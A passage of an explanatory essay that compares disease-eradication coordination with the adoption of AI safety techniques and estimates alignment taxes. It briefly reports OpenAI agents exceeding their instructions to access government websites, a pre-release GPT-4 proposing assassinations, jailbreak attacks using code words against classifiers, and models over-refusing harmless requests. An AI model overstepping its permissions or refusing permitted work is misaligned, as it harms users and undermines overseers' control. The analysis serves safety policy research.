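An example with invented prices shows how this can go wrong. Let *R*₀ be 5, so that the threshold is 80%. Suppose the disease costs each inhabitant of the world $5 a year if no country vaccinates. Vaccinating one person costs $20, so immunising 80% of a country costs $16 per inhabitant. Assume this is a single payment, because nobody needs the vaccine after eradication. At a discount rate of 5%, ending a $5 yearly cost for ever is worth $5/0.05, or $100 per inhabitant. Eradication is therefore an excellent investment for the world, since it costs only $16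 per inhabitant.

Now suppose every country but one has eliminated the disease, so the last country no longer imports infections. If it doesn't vaccinate, the disease costs each of its inhabitants α × $5 × 0.8 a year. The formula includes the 0.8 because Barrett makes the remaining risk depend on how far the country's vaccination rate is below the threshold.

| Weight of infection at home (α) | Yearly cost of the disease in the last country | Value of ending it for ever | Cost of elimination | What the country does |
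|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.40 | $8 | $16 | Refuses |
| 0.2 | $0.80 | $16 | $16 | Is indifferent |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $40 | $16 | Eliminates |

(At these prices, vaccinating only part of the population isn't worthwhile for the last country either.) In the first row, the other countries' success has already removed most of the last country's problem. Removing the rest isn't worth $16 to that country, although it would free the whole world from the disease. In the strict version of the five-developer game, a promise that everyone else will adopt would be enough to bring about universal adoption. A similar promise doesn't help here, because every other country has already eliminated the disease and the last country still doesn't find it worthwhile. Barrett concludes that coordination will sometimes fail even when eradication is clearly worth its cost, and that countries will then need an institution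 able to enforce an agreement.

The model assumes identical countries, so it has no equilibrium in which some eliminate the disease and others do not. But in 1967 smallpox was gone from rich countries and common in many poor ones. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004) therefore looks at what individual countries stood to gain from eradication. The United States would save about $150 million a year, mainly by no longer vaccinating. India would gain about as much, mainly from avoided infections, and elimination would cost it only about $17 million more than it was already spending. India had a strong incentive to eliminate smallpox and had tried to do so alone, but it lacked the technical and managerial skill.

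The last countries with smallpox were willing to eliminate it but could not manage alone, so others had to send experts, vaccine and money, which economists call shoring up the weakest link. The last-country problem, as the model describes it, was therefore probably not why smallpox persisted. Enforcement would have achieved little, because penalties would not have given these countries the skills to run a search programme.

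### Who paid, and how nearly they didn't

The World Health Assembly first approved global smallpox eradication in 1959, unanimously and on a Soviet proposal, but provided almost no money. For several years, the programme's full-time headquarters staff was one medical officer and a secretary. In 1966 the Assembly debated for three days whether to give the programme a real budget of $2.4 million a year. The resolution passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed. The money came to roughly $50,000 a year for each country that needed a programme.

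The WHO expected donors to supply the rest, but in the first seven years they together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Sweden and others made large contributions from about 1974, when only five endemic countries were left. Even then the programme could barely sustain itself, and support fell again after the last case, long before certification was complete. International spending from 1967 to 1979 was $98 million, about twice the forecast. The endemic countries spent roughly $200 million.

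This was a tiny sum compared with the benefits, though Barrett's estimates of the benefit-cost ratio vary. The 2003 paper puts it at about 90 to 1, the 2004 paper at 450 to 1, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) at above 400 to 1. The 2004 paper estimates that smallpox cost the world about $1.35 billion a year, so at a discount rate of 3%, avoiding it for ever is worth $45 billion. Barrett divides that by the roughly $100 million of international money. The 2003 paper does not explain its ratio, but also counting the endemic countries' spending and using a 5% discount rate gives almost exactly 90 to 1.

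| Discount rate | International spending only (about $100 million) | All spending ($298 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 450 to 1 | 151 to 1 |
| 5% | 270 to 1 | 91 to 1 |

Leaving out the endemic countries' $200 million is defensible, because few of them spent much more on eradication than they had been spending on control. The benefits are less certain. About $1 billion of the yearly $1.35 billion is lost economic output, which Fenner and colleagues extrapolated from a single analysis of India. But even if we count only the $350 million a year that rich countries were spending to keep smallpox out, the ratio of benefits to all the costs at 5% is still about 23 to 1.

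The eradication campaign nearly failed for lack of money, although Barrett calculates that the United States would have earned a return of 50 to 1 by financing the whole international effort alone. With a return that high, free riding should not have been a problem. Barrett suggests two reasons for the shortage. The United States may have hoped that others would contribute, or thought it fair that they should. The gains were also spread so thinly within each country that nobody opposed eradication or lobbied hard for it. Fenner and colleagues put more weight on the fact that donors had just watched the campaign against malaria fail.

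### Malaria and polio

The WHO had started its malaria campaign in 1955, relying mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, over eight times the cost of the smallpox campaign. It also had strong political support. National malaria chiefs reported directly to heads of state and paid their staff better than the ordinary health services did. But the campaign required the same detailed organisation in every country, while the smallpox programme let each country adapt its methods. Spraying was also a weaker tool than a vaccine that protected people for years after one dose. The malaria campaign's failure made many experts doubt that any disease could be eradicated, and some agencies adopted a policy of not funding another attempt.

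The polio campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* (2025) reports that wild polio cases fell from 350,000 a year to 12 in 2023, and that two of the three types of the virus are gone. The third was still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In 2004 Barrett calculated that eradicating polio, like eradicating smallpox, was in the interest of countries such as the United States. At that time the campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. It had far more money than the smallpox programme did, so the delay suggests that good incentives and funding are not enough.

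Many people who carry polio have no symptoms, and doctors need a specialised laboratory to confirm a case. In Sudan the virus once circulated undetected for up to five years. The oral vaccine needs several doses and spoils in the heat. Rarely, the weakened virus in it regains its strength and spreads, and one such outbreak in Nigeria caused 278 confirmed cases between 2005 and 2009. In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano stopped taking part in vaccination because they believed the vaccine contained HIV and drugs that cause sterility, and polio spread from there to several countries that had been free of it.

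Missed deadlines have also hurt other campaigns. According to *Challenges to global measles eradication* (2017), the rising cost of polio eradication discouraged donors from backing measles eradication, just as the malaria campaign had discouraged them from backing smallpox eradication. Henderson and Klepac count seven global eradication programmes up to 2013, of which only the smallpox programme had succeeded, so any lessons from smallpox are drawn from the one success.

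### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

Smallpox was an unusually easy case in several ways that matter for AI. Whole countries had already eliminated the disease by vaccination before the intensified campaign started, so the campaign's leaders knew that the technique worked at full scale. No safety technique for advanced AI has a comparable record. The virus also stayed the same, and one dose of vaccine protected a person for many years. AI models change every few months and attackers adapt to new defences, so a technique that works on this year's models may need more research before it works on next year's, and discovery may never be finished as it was for smallpox.

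A country that vaccinated its people did not fall behind its neighbours, because its workers were healthier and its exports were no more expensive. But an AI developer that accepts a slower or more restricted model for the sake of safety may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The countries that lagged in the smallpox campaign mostly wanted to succeed and needed help. Some AI developers may also need help adopting safety measures, particularly smaller ones without large safety teams, but others could have the skill and still prefer not to adopt them.

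The biggest difference between smallpox eradication and AI safety may be that eradication has an end point. Rich countries benefited from paying for vaccination in poor ones because they could then stop vaccinating at home. Developers will probably have to keep using safety techniques for as long as they build dangerous models, which makes AI safety more like permanent disease control. Barrett points out that control gives countries much weaker incentives than eradication, because they can free ride on their neighbours and no final saving repays the donors.

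Polio is a closer comparison for AI safety than smallpox in some respects. A child could recognise smallpox, but a model with a dangerous flaw may behave normally for a long time, like a person who carries polio without symptoms. An AI campaign would have one advantage over the campaigns against both diseases, since it would have to reach perhaps a dozen companies. The smallpox campaign had to reach more than a billion people in countries with few roads or clinics.

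The experience with substandard vaccine applies to AI safety better than the rest of the smallpox history because it depended on how organisations behave and very little on biology. In 1967 almost every country had adopted smallpox vaccination, but most of the vaccine in the endemic countries was substandard. The smallpox campaign discovered this only when outside laboratories tested the batches that countries were using. Similarly, two AI companies could both report that they filter dangerous material out of their training data when only one of the filters works.

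## How to estimate what a safety technique costs its adopter

In the five-developer game, adopting the technique cost each developer 4, and much of the outcome depended on that number. For a real technique, someone has to estimate this cost, which AI researchers call the alignment tax. It is everything a developer gives up in performance, computing, money or time by using the technique.

### The alignment tax and its parts

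The idea of an alignment tax comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *Alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a 2017 essay in which he argued that aligning an advanced AI, or getting it to do what its makers intend, adds significant development time. Wiktionary's entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a loss of competence rather than time, since a developer might have to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what people want and one that is more competent.

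Later writers counted money as well as time and competence. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also explains that developers are reluctant to accept these burdens because, before a release, they think more about a faster rival, or about precautions that might turn out to be unnecessary, than about an accident. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly rates a method on performance, cost and date. It estimates that training AIs to have human values would reduce performance only slightly and require little money, but would probably take longer to get right than other methods.

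Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the most practical classification in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes. An adopter needs slightly finer categories, because a performance tax can affect its finances in several ways.

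| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost capability | Run the same tests before and after, then find how much extra computing restores the old score |
| Extra computing per query | Compare the computing bill for the same traffic with and without the technique |
| Wrongly refused requests | Count refusals of harmless requests, in all traffic and in the fields most affected |
| Engineering work | Add up staff time, data and testing |
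| Release delay | Multiply the days added to the release date by the new model's expected daily profit |
| Lost customers | Estimate how many leave for a rival without the technique, and the profit on each |

Leike's method is useful because it converts lost capability into extra computing, which a developer can budget for more easily than lost points on a benchmark. Suppose a safer model does worse at some task but matches the old model if it writes two answers and keeps the better one. It then needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's second example, a model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which Leike counts as a 40% tax. By the definition it should be 30%, since three of the four answers are extra, unless the model makes a first attempt and then writes four more. The method works only when more computing restores the lost performance, and more computing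 doesn't help a user whose legitimate request the model refuses.

### Human feedback, a technique that paid for itself

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was Gleave's example of a safety technique that spread without any law requiring it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. They trained a second model to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward for training the robot. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and then ChatGPT.

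Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, which is not a small tax. The work took about nine months because the steps had to be done in order: collecting example prompts and answers, training on them, collecting people's comparisons of answers, training a model to predict those comparisons, and so on. The first version also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in mostly fixed this.

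Customers still preferred InstructGPT. A raw language model such as GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, whether or not that helps the user, so it is hard to use. In OpenAI's comparisons, people on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few worked examples to imitate. The standard tests showed a loss where customers experienced a large gain, so an estimate based on the tests alone would have predicted slow adoption.

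We shouldn't expect the same of safety training in general. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that alignment work often makes a system both safer and more useful, and that companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback in two rounds, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Someone who tested the model between the rounds found that it tried to satisfy any request, however vile. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Both rounds used the same technique, but the round that made the product more helpful did little against misuse. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public funders to look for work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves the product.

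Leike concedes that the figures on customer preference leave out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter content restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and more people used those competitors. The products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the restrictions.

### Two generations of a safety classifier

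The best published figures for a technique that brings in no customers by itself come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes two extra models, called classifiers, that guard the main one. One checks the user's input and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it, and either can block the exchange. The researchers listed permitted kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and had a language model generate training examples from the list. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

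Running the classifiers increased the computing needed to serve users by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype refused far more of these requests because its designers prioritized robustness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added computing and refusals limited the system's deployment, and they set out to reduce both.

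They first replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This caught attacks that the old system missed, such as a request for a recipe with harmless code words in place of the chemicals, but it used 50% more compute. Next they put a classifier that needs less compute in front. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the two together use 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. Finally they replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity while it writes. For one open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

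| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attack queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, the 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The computing overhead fell by over 96% in about a year while protection improved. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of roughly 1%, which is consistent with that drop, since a 96.5% reduction from the original 23.7% leaves about 0.8%.

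The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs themselves, the 2025 design refused 0.073% of requests, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Overall, research made this technique far cheaper to run and somewhat reduced how often it refuses requests.

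The average effect can also be low when a few users are heavily affected, because classifiers of this kind block questions about biology, chemistry and similar fields, which most users never ask. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless ones, so a biologist would have met about a fifth as many wrong refusals, with almost the same caution about toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing in either group. A developer that sells to laboratories should run a test like this on its own customers' work before relying on an average over all traffic.

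### Capability lost in reasoning models

Classifiers leave the main model's parameters unchanged, but techniques that retrain the model can make it worse at other things. Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, they found that teaching a model to reason weakened its safety. Safety training afterwards restored the model's safety but lowered its accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two safety training datasets they compared, the one that restored more safety also lowered accuracy more. They called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for models trained to reason first and to be safe second.

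Others soon looked for ways to avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including using safety examples written by a reasoning model itself, using examples with shorter reasoning, and keeping the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training.

One of the newest methods comes with an exact definition of the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, let *J* be a model's average score on reasoning tasks and define the tax as

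*T* = max(0, *J* before safety training − *J* after it).

If a model performs better after safety training, the performance loss is zero. One method trains on safety and reasoning together. At each step, it calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two partly oppose each other, it removes the opposing part from the safety change. For example, suppose the reasoning change is (1, 0), one step to the right, and the safety change is (−1, 2), one step left and two up. The method changes the safety step to (0, 2), which still improves safety and, for a small enough step, doesn't harm reasoning.

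The researchers applied the technique to three sizes of an open reasoning model and compared it with other methods, including an earlier one called STAR-1. The scores are averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | After SAVeR² | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 43.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 61.46 |
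| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 68.70 |

On these figures, STAR-1 clearly reduces performance. The largest model lost 4.65 points and did worse on all five tests. The changes after SAVeR² are too small to mean much, since one of the five tests is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where a single extra correct answer raises the average by 0.67 points. It is fair to say that SAVeR² causes no measurable loss, but not that it improves scores. The researchers also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

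But the definition covers only reasoning, and most of the harm to the model's performance was elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that look suspicious. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of them, and after SAVeR² it refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.3% but slightly lowered the safety score. The safety scores in the main comparison match the version without the extra training, so the model that kept its reasoning ability seems to be the one that refused nearly half of these prompts. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, and the figures can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%. But they show that a developer who checks only the reasoning scores could wrongly conclude that the technique has no drawbacks.

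All this evidence comes from open models well below the present frontier, so a frontier developer can't take a figure from it for its own model. It is still good evidence that the tax depends heavily on the method, and that two methods with similar safety scores can differ by several points of capability.

### Delay, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Delay can easily cost more than everything else combined. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had gone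 beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the decision as one not to release the model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The release of GPT-6 Astra, like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, depended on safety requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own rules, so it needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes precautions that begin long before release. The company keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its own staff use them. These checks take time, and failing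 them delays a model further.

OpenAI has not said how much the delay cost, and outsiders can only put bounds on the figure. Leike points out that each day of delay loses revenue even without competitors, if customers would have paid for the model as it was. Competitors make the loss larger and perhaps permanent. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, which also measures how long a leading developer could wait before customers could download an equally good model.

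How much a technique delays a release depends on the developer's safety standard as much as on the technique. OpenAI had already decided not to release a model that behaved like this one. For a developer in that position, a technique that reliably stopped unauthorised behaviour would bring the release forward, so the delay it added would be negative. If a developer had no such standard, the technique would only push its release back by weeks.

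### Why a follower's bill differs from the discoverer's

A developer that adopts a technique later does not have to repeat the search for it. Anthropic's researchers tested three other designs with nearly 1.5 million attack queries before settling on the probe, then tested the probe for an estimated 1,736 hours. A competitor can start with the final design, shown in the last row of the table. Later adopters also benefit from existing tools and data. At OpenAI, these cut a round of human-feedback training from nine months to about three, although Leike warns that the saving will not last because more capable models will eventually need different techniques.

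Other costs are higher for a follower. A probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, so nobody can copy Anthropic's. Each adopter has to train its own probe on its own examples and repeat the testing against attacks. A company that sells access to another developer's model may not be able to see the internal activity. Developers also tend to publish the techniques that worked well on their own systems, so published costs are probably lower than a typical follower's.

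Percentages also don't carry over well from one developer to another. Anthropic's figure of about 1% is for guarding Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. If a follower used an equally expensive classifier to guard a model that cost a fifth as much to run, the overhead would be about 5%. The same applies to engineering costs. Leike notes that most of the work of aligning a language model is independent of the model's size, so a $12 million project that is negligible for the largest companies could be a serious expense for a small one.

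### A worked sheet for one adopter

Suppose a developer considering classifiers sells $2 billion of AI services a year and spends $800 million on the computing to provide them, so it keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales. The overhead and refusal rates below are Anthropic's, and the other numbers are invented.

Twenty engineers at $500,000 each and $2 million of testing cost $12 million. The work delays the next model by two weeks, and that model would earn an extra $6 million a week. If rivals don't use classifiers, the developer will lose some customers to those rivals, amounting to 3% of sales with the expensive 2025 design and 1% with the 2026 design. The last column shows the costs if someone has published the 2026 design as a tested package, which cuts the engineering to $4 million, the delay to one week and the lost sales to 0.5%.

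| First-year cost, $ million | 2025 design | 2026 design | 2026 design as a package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing (23.7% or 1% of $800 million) | 189.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Profit on refused requests (0.38% or 0.05% of sales) | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lost capability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering and testing | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Delay | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| **Cost if every rival adopts** | **218.2** | **32.6** | **18.6** |
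| Customers lost to rivals without classifiers | 36.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| **Cost if no rival adopts** | **254.2** | **44.6** | **24.6** |

The next step is to estimate the developer's private benefit. Suppose the classifiers cut the yearly chance of a disaster traced to its model from 2% to 0.4%, and such a disaster would cost the company $1.5 billion in damages and lost business. The reduction in risk is worth $24 million a year. Suppose also that cautious customers, such as hospitals, bring in another $16 million of yearly profit because the safeguard exists. The total private benefit is $40 million a year.

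With the 2025 design, the developer refuses to adopt, whatever its rivals do. With the 2026 design, it adopts if they all do and refuses if none does, so doubt about its rivals is what holds it back. With the package, it adopts regardless. Research has moved it through all three rows of the diagnostic table, much as research spending in Hoel and de Zeeuw's model lowers the adoption cost *c*(*M*) until adopting is in each country's own interest. The middle column also shows where to spend next. Computing is now only a quarter of the $32.6 million, and engineering and delay make up nearly all the rest, so a still more efficient classifier would change little.

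The answer depends heavily on some of the guesses. If the delay were three months instead of two weeks, it would cost $78 million, and the developer would not adopt the 2026 design in any case. The $16 million profit from hospitals is also doubtful. If hospitals chose this developer only because its rivals had no safeguard, that profit would disappear once everyone adopted. The benefit would then fall to $24 million, and the developer would no longer pay $32.6 million in return for a promise of universal adoption.

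The sheet leaves out harm to everyone else because the developer doesn't count it either. If the disaster would do $50 billion of damage to the public, cutting its chance by 1.6 percentage points is worth $800 million a year. At $218 million, even the 2025 design would have been a bargain for society, but this developer would have turned it down.

Research can lower every line above the first total. It can also shrink the line for lost customers, since fewer people leave over a shorter delay or a rarer refusal, but it can't remove that line while the technique costs anything and some rival does without it. A common rule can remove it at no cost in computing or engineering, because the business this developer loses goes to its rivals. The rule has to cover every supplier the customers might turn to, including those with open-weight models. It doesn't change the other lines, so it would have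 been an expensive way to spread the 2025 design.

Without such a rule, a developer may protect itself by making its safety standards conditional on what its rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated safety framework let the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This limits what OpenAI can lose to a careless rival, but it also means that one holdout could lead a developer that had already adopted safeguards to loosen them. OpenAI has since promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary industry standards and to argue for compatible international approaches that would also determine when development should slow or stop.

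## How to tell whether developers will trade added safety for speed

The classifiers in the worked sheet cut one developer's yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.4%. The lower figure holds only if the developer keeps building the same models and releasing them just as widely. With better safeguards, it may decide to release a more powerful model or give its AI agents more freedom. Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk elsewhere. If the effect is strong enough, the world could be no safer even after every frontier developer adopts a technique that works.

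### Evidence from the road

The idea became famous through cars. According to the essay *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay also reports especially strong evidence for a large effect in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series.

Other safety measures have clearly helped. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* cites seat belts and bicycle helmets as cases where risk compensation reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it. Making aeroplanes safer than the first prototypes increased the total number of crashes, because nobody would use planes that crashed that often. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight.

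Whether people trade added safety for speed probably depends on what they gain by taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, while an airline that flew recklessly would save its passengers only a few minutes. AI developers competing for customers look more like racing drivers, but we can't use the comparison to estimate how much added safety they would trade for speed.

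### How much faster cancels the gain

A simple model from *Notes on risk compensation* has one developer and no rivals. Let *C* be how far the developer pushes its AI's capability and deployment, or its speed for short, and let *S* be the amount of safety work available. The chance of catastrophe is *C*²/*S*. The developer gets *C* if it avoids catastrophe and nothing otherwise, so it chooses the speed that maximises

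(1 − *C*²/*S*) × *C*.

The developer's best speed is *C* = √(*S*/3), which always gives a risk of one third. If *S* is 300, the developer picks a speed of 10 and gets an average payoff of 6.67. Suppose a new technique then doubles *S* to 600, which halves the risk at any given speed.

| Speed after the technique arrives | Risk of catastrophe | Average value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (unchanged) | 16.7% | 8.33 |
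| 12 | 24.0% | 9.12 |
| 14.1 | 33.3% | 9.43 |
| 16 | 42.7% | 9.17 |

The developer does best by going 41% faster, which exactly cancels the safety gain. The speed increase needed to cancel the gain depends on how steeply risk rises with speed. The developer would have to double its speed if risk were proportional to speed, but go only 26% faster if risk rose with the cube of speed.

This developer can lose only the value of its AI. Suppose instead that it also gets 10 from the world surviving, so that it maximises (1 − *C*²/*S*) × (*C* + 10). It starts out more cautious, at a speed of 7.2 and a risk of 17%. When the technique arrives, it speeds up to 11.2 and the risk rises to 21%. The risk rises because the developer had been limiting its speed a lot, and now has less reason to.

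A developer that isn't holding back can't speed up in response. If its hardware limits it to a speed of 10, it stays at 10 and the technique halves the risk. One reader of the essay objected that AI developers were already going almost as fast as they could, so safety work was simply good. The author agreed that there was little restraint so far, but thought there was a good chance this would change as systems became more valuable and more dangerous. By September 2026 there was at least some restraint, since OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for failing the company's safety standards.

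### Why rivals matter

Competition gives developers a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

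Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team wins 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

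1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
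| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous here. Knowledge does too, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions. But extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

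The result about knowledge is also disputed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Keeping developers ignorant of one another's capabilities based on the earlier model would be unwise.

The game has no safety breakthroughs, but we can add one. The five hostile teams that know nothing choose *s* = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. Suppose a new technique halves how much precautions slow a team down, so that its score is *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score doesn't change who wins, so this is the original game with μ raised from 2 to 4. The teams then take more precautions, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

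Now suppose the technique leaves the alignment tax unchanged but halves the chance of disaster at every level of *s*. If the teams kept the same precautions, the chance would fall to 30%. But each unit of precaution prevents only half as much risk as before, and winning is worth more because disaster is less likely. The teams therefore drop all their precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ had been 4 from the start, the same technique would have raised the chance from 20% to 50%. So racing developers are safer with a technique that lowers the alignment tax than with one that protects them regardless of their precautions.

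### When a breakthrough lowers total risk

Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled how companies respond to a breakthrough, and Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive tool. Each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough lets companies reach any given performance more safely. They then trade some of the added safety for higher performance to outcompete their rivals, and can end up trading away all of it.

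Whether companies trade added safety for speed depends on how close they are to a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't usefully speed up, so a safety breakthrough always reduces risk. Companies well short of it may speed up enough to cancel out a small breakthrough completely. Their total safety starts to rise only once alignment has become cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. Small improvements therefore do the most good among companies that care little about safety, because these are already going as fast as they can. A breakthrough may also help researchers push the boundary outwards, in which case even companies at the boundary could trade some of the added safety for speed.

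In this model, a breakthrough raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice. *Notes on risk compensation* takes the danger more seriously. It expects added safety to raise total risk when developers have something to lose and are holding back a lot, but in most cases it expects developers to offset only part of the added safety.

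A developer's position in the race can also affect this choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. States that fall behind may be more patient. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

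### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

If laggards take more risks, it seems natural to help them catch up. Jensen and colleagues show why this can go wrong. In their model, each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. Its performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β, and its share of everyone's performance is its chance of winning. Its odds of not causing a disaster are

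*s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

The exponent θ measures the safety tax, which here means how much harder safety becomes as performance grows. The model has no simple solution, so the researchers computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values. Their results are patterns they found in those computations and have not been proved to hold in general.

When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the world less safe if θ exceeds α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which makes the threshold 1. If a developer then quadruples its computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29% when θ is 1.5 and rise by 41% when θ is 0.5.

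Subsidizing one developer has less predictable effects. When the safety tax is moderately high, half-price computing for the more productive developer improves safety, because a bigger lead lets it spend less on performance. The same subsidy for the weaker developer narrows the gap and encourages both to neglect safety. At a still higher tax, any ordinary subsidy reduces safety. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete makes the world safe in this model, but only because the prize for winning is fixed and the winner has no other use for performance.

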